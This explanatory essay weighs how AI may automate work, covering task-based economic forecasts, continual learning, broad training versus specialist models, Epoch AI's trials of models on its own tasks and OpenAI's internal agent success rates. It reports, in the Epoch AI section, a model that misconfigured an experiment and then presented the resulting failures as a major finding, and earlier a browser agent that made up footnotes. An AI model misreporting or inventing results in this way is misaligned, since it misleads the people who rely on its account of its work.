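An Epoch AI researcher also tried to hand three real tasks to AI models. One was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch AI's own website, which takes a person about two hours. Claude and ChatGPT could write a passable essay, but neither could reliably move one between web pages. Claude, working through a browser, struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes.

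These failures are ten months old, and the researcher gave even odds that an agent would manage the task by mid-2028. But even as agents improve, automating one part of a job shifts the bottleneck to another. If a model writes better podcast questions than the staff, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Epoch AI warns that people who reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI will master it tend to expect automation too early.

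This weakens the assumption that an economy is a list of tasks that can each be given to a specialist. People often can't tell what the next bottleneck will be until they reach it. Each new bottleneck is also a task, and somebody can train a model for it, but the training would often start late. A model that could pick up the new work by itself would have a clear advantage.

### Tasks that no model can do yet

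Lists of tasks can also lead forecasters to expect too little. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, criticizes an influential estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu from 2024. Its reasoning runs as follows:

- Language models could affect about 20% of US work, measured by wages.
- Automation would be worth its cost for about 23% of that, which leaves 4.6% of all work.
- On that 4.6%, costs would fall by about 15%, which raises productivity there by about 17.6%.

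Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives a gain of about 0.8% for the whole economy over ten years. (Acemoglu's own figure was 0.7%.)

Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for a cheaper and better version of the language models of the time, but that it's a mistake to assume AI won't gain new abilities. A 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, all of which models had learned to do by 2025. Most future gains should come from tasks that AI can't yet do at all.

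In the invented economy, every task can have a specialist if somebody pays for it. Erdil's argument implies that in reality, progress means both that specialists get cheaper and that models can be trained to do tasks they couldn't have been trained to do before at any price. We can learn something about the first kind of progress from present costs, but hardly anything about the second.

### Does training skills one by one show that models can't learn?

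Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI (and isn't the Patel who co-wrote *GDPx*), doubts that models can learn on the job as people do. Developers pay for practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. People don't need to practice with every program before an employer hires them, because they can learn at work. Patel argues that this training would be pointless if models could do the same, so the spending on it suggests that they can't. Much of a job also consists of small tasks specific to one workplace, and nobody will ever build practice environments for those.

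When many customers need a skill, training a model on it in advance is weaker evidence that the model learns poorly, because doing so can make sense even for a good learner. A developer who trains a model to use spreadsheets does so once, and every copy then has the skill. Without that training, each customer would have to wait while its own copy learned it. Schools teach children to write for much the same reason, though many could learn at work.

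Patel's argument is much stronger for work specific to one company. Bridgewater had to train a model even for tasks that its investors find trivial. Epoch AI's researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments over two rounds on an article it had drafted. The model fixed some problems but introduced others, and the researcher would rather have started again. An employee who got that much feedback would probably do better on the next article, but a model whose weights don't change keeps only what someone puts into its next prompt.

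Epoch AI expects newer models to have more continual learning, which should help with this. Erdil roughly estimates when AI might learn as efficiently as a person. A human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations by the age of 30. Developers already use more than that to train a frontier model, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most $10^{45}$ operations, and Erdil assumes that AI developers have so far used up to $10^{30}$. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any of the 15 factors of ten between those figures, and total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. Erdil halves this because the model may be wrong, then says the chance of human-level AI should be significantly higher than 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

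The even spread over 15 factors of ten is a guess, so the result is little more than a reason not to rule out the possibility. But the last step of the argument matters for fine-tuning. An AI system that learns much less efficiently than a person could still do the person's job if it got enough training beforehand.

### The case for very broad training

Supporters of broad training can accept Patel's description of what developers do but argue that a thousand practice environments could produce general skill rather than substitute for it. Varied pretraining text let GPT-3 pick up tasks from a few examples, and RL on enough different kinds of work might make models similarly flexible at planning, checking results and recovering from mistakes.

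Developers would buy practice environments under either view, but the two views differ on whether the training helps with tasks that none of the environments cover. Such training did help in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, but Chen and colleagues found only a small benefit for software repair, which was unlike any of their training fields.

The share of the economy that broad training can automate therefore depends on how much the unusual tasks at ordinary companies differ from the tasks a developer would think to include in training. None of these experiments measures that difference.

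### Broadly trained models at a research group

Epoch AI has since tested newer models on more of its own work. In its October round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee.

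A model can score 65% without having done 65% of the work. Epoch AI would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the tested models. A reader who trusted that conclusion would have been misled even if most of the experiment was sound.

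*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center about as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

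These results count against the assumption that broad training has already produced a model that can take on any office job. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, and a model that can't recognize the better version will struggle to learn on the job by judging its own attempts.

They are weaker evidence that AI can't automate single tasks. Hong and colleagues had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models fail will remain. Fable 5.1 is also a general model, and no one at Epoch AI trained a specialist model to make the charts.

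### Agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a company whose researchers already delegate a lot of work to AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents worked without human help to complete an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

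The success rate for longer tasks is surprisingly high. If a task of twice the length were two shorter tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, the agents would finish only 21% of them. So errors don't seem to accumulate as fast as in the earlier example of a job with 20 independent steps. Agents may notice and repair some of their mistakes. Researchers may also hand over long tasks only when they look easy, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the figures alone.

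The agents' success rate varied far more with the kind of work than with its length. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. This weakens the idea that a broadly trained model becomes equally dependable at everything. Even with one general system, a company may automate its work task by task, as the system becomes reliable enough at each kind.

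The rapid improvement since March supports the case for broad training, but OpenAI knows its own research work better than anyone and can train its agents on similar tasks. Success at OpenAI may therefore be partly in-distribution, and work at an insurer's office would be a better test of transfer.

### Work that a program can't mark

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified answers, where progress has been fast. In their CRUX project, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected.

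This matters for RL, which needs some way to score answers. If developers train mainly on work that a program can check, a widening gap suggests that the resulting skill doesn't carry over well to work that is harder to check. Hong and colleagues found the same division at Epoch AI, where models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgment. OpenAI's figures fit this division less well, because the agents did worst on the code that runs a model, even though programs can test much of it.

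Experts can still label examples for fine-tuning a model on open-ended work, as Bridgewater's did. That helps specialized models more than it helps a general model, because each such task needs its own experts. In the invented economy, the need for experts would raise the cost of the specialized models whose training nobody can automate.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so they ask whether regulators and researchers could make the testing faster. They don't expect the effects to be small. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

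If they are right, the narrowness of fine-tuned models isn't the main obstacle to automation. Drugs discovered by a perfectly robust specialist model would need the same trials as drugs discovered by a fragile one. Slow organizations would also prevent the sudden automation that Drexler's critic expected from easy adaptation, whichever kind of model they used.

### From general agents back to specialists

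OpenAI's agents are expensive as well as uneven. The company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. At 250 working days a year, the median comes to $600,000, three times the cost of a specialist in the invented economy. Few employers could justify that expense for a clerk, though OpenAI can for its own researchers.

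However, a company can first use a general model to do a task, then train a smaller model on the answers that pass review. This avoids most of the cost of expert labels, but it works only if the general model already gives enough good answers and someone can identify them.
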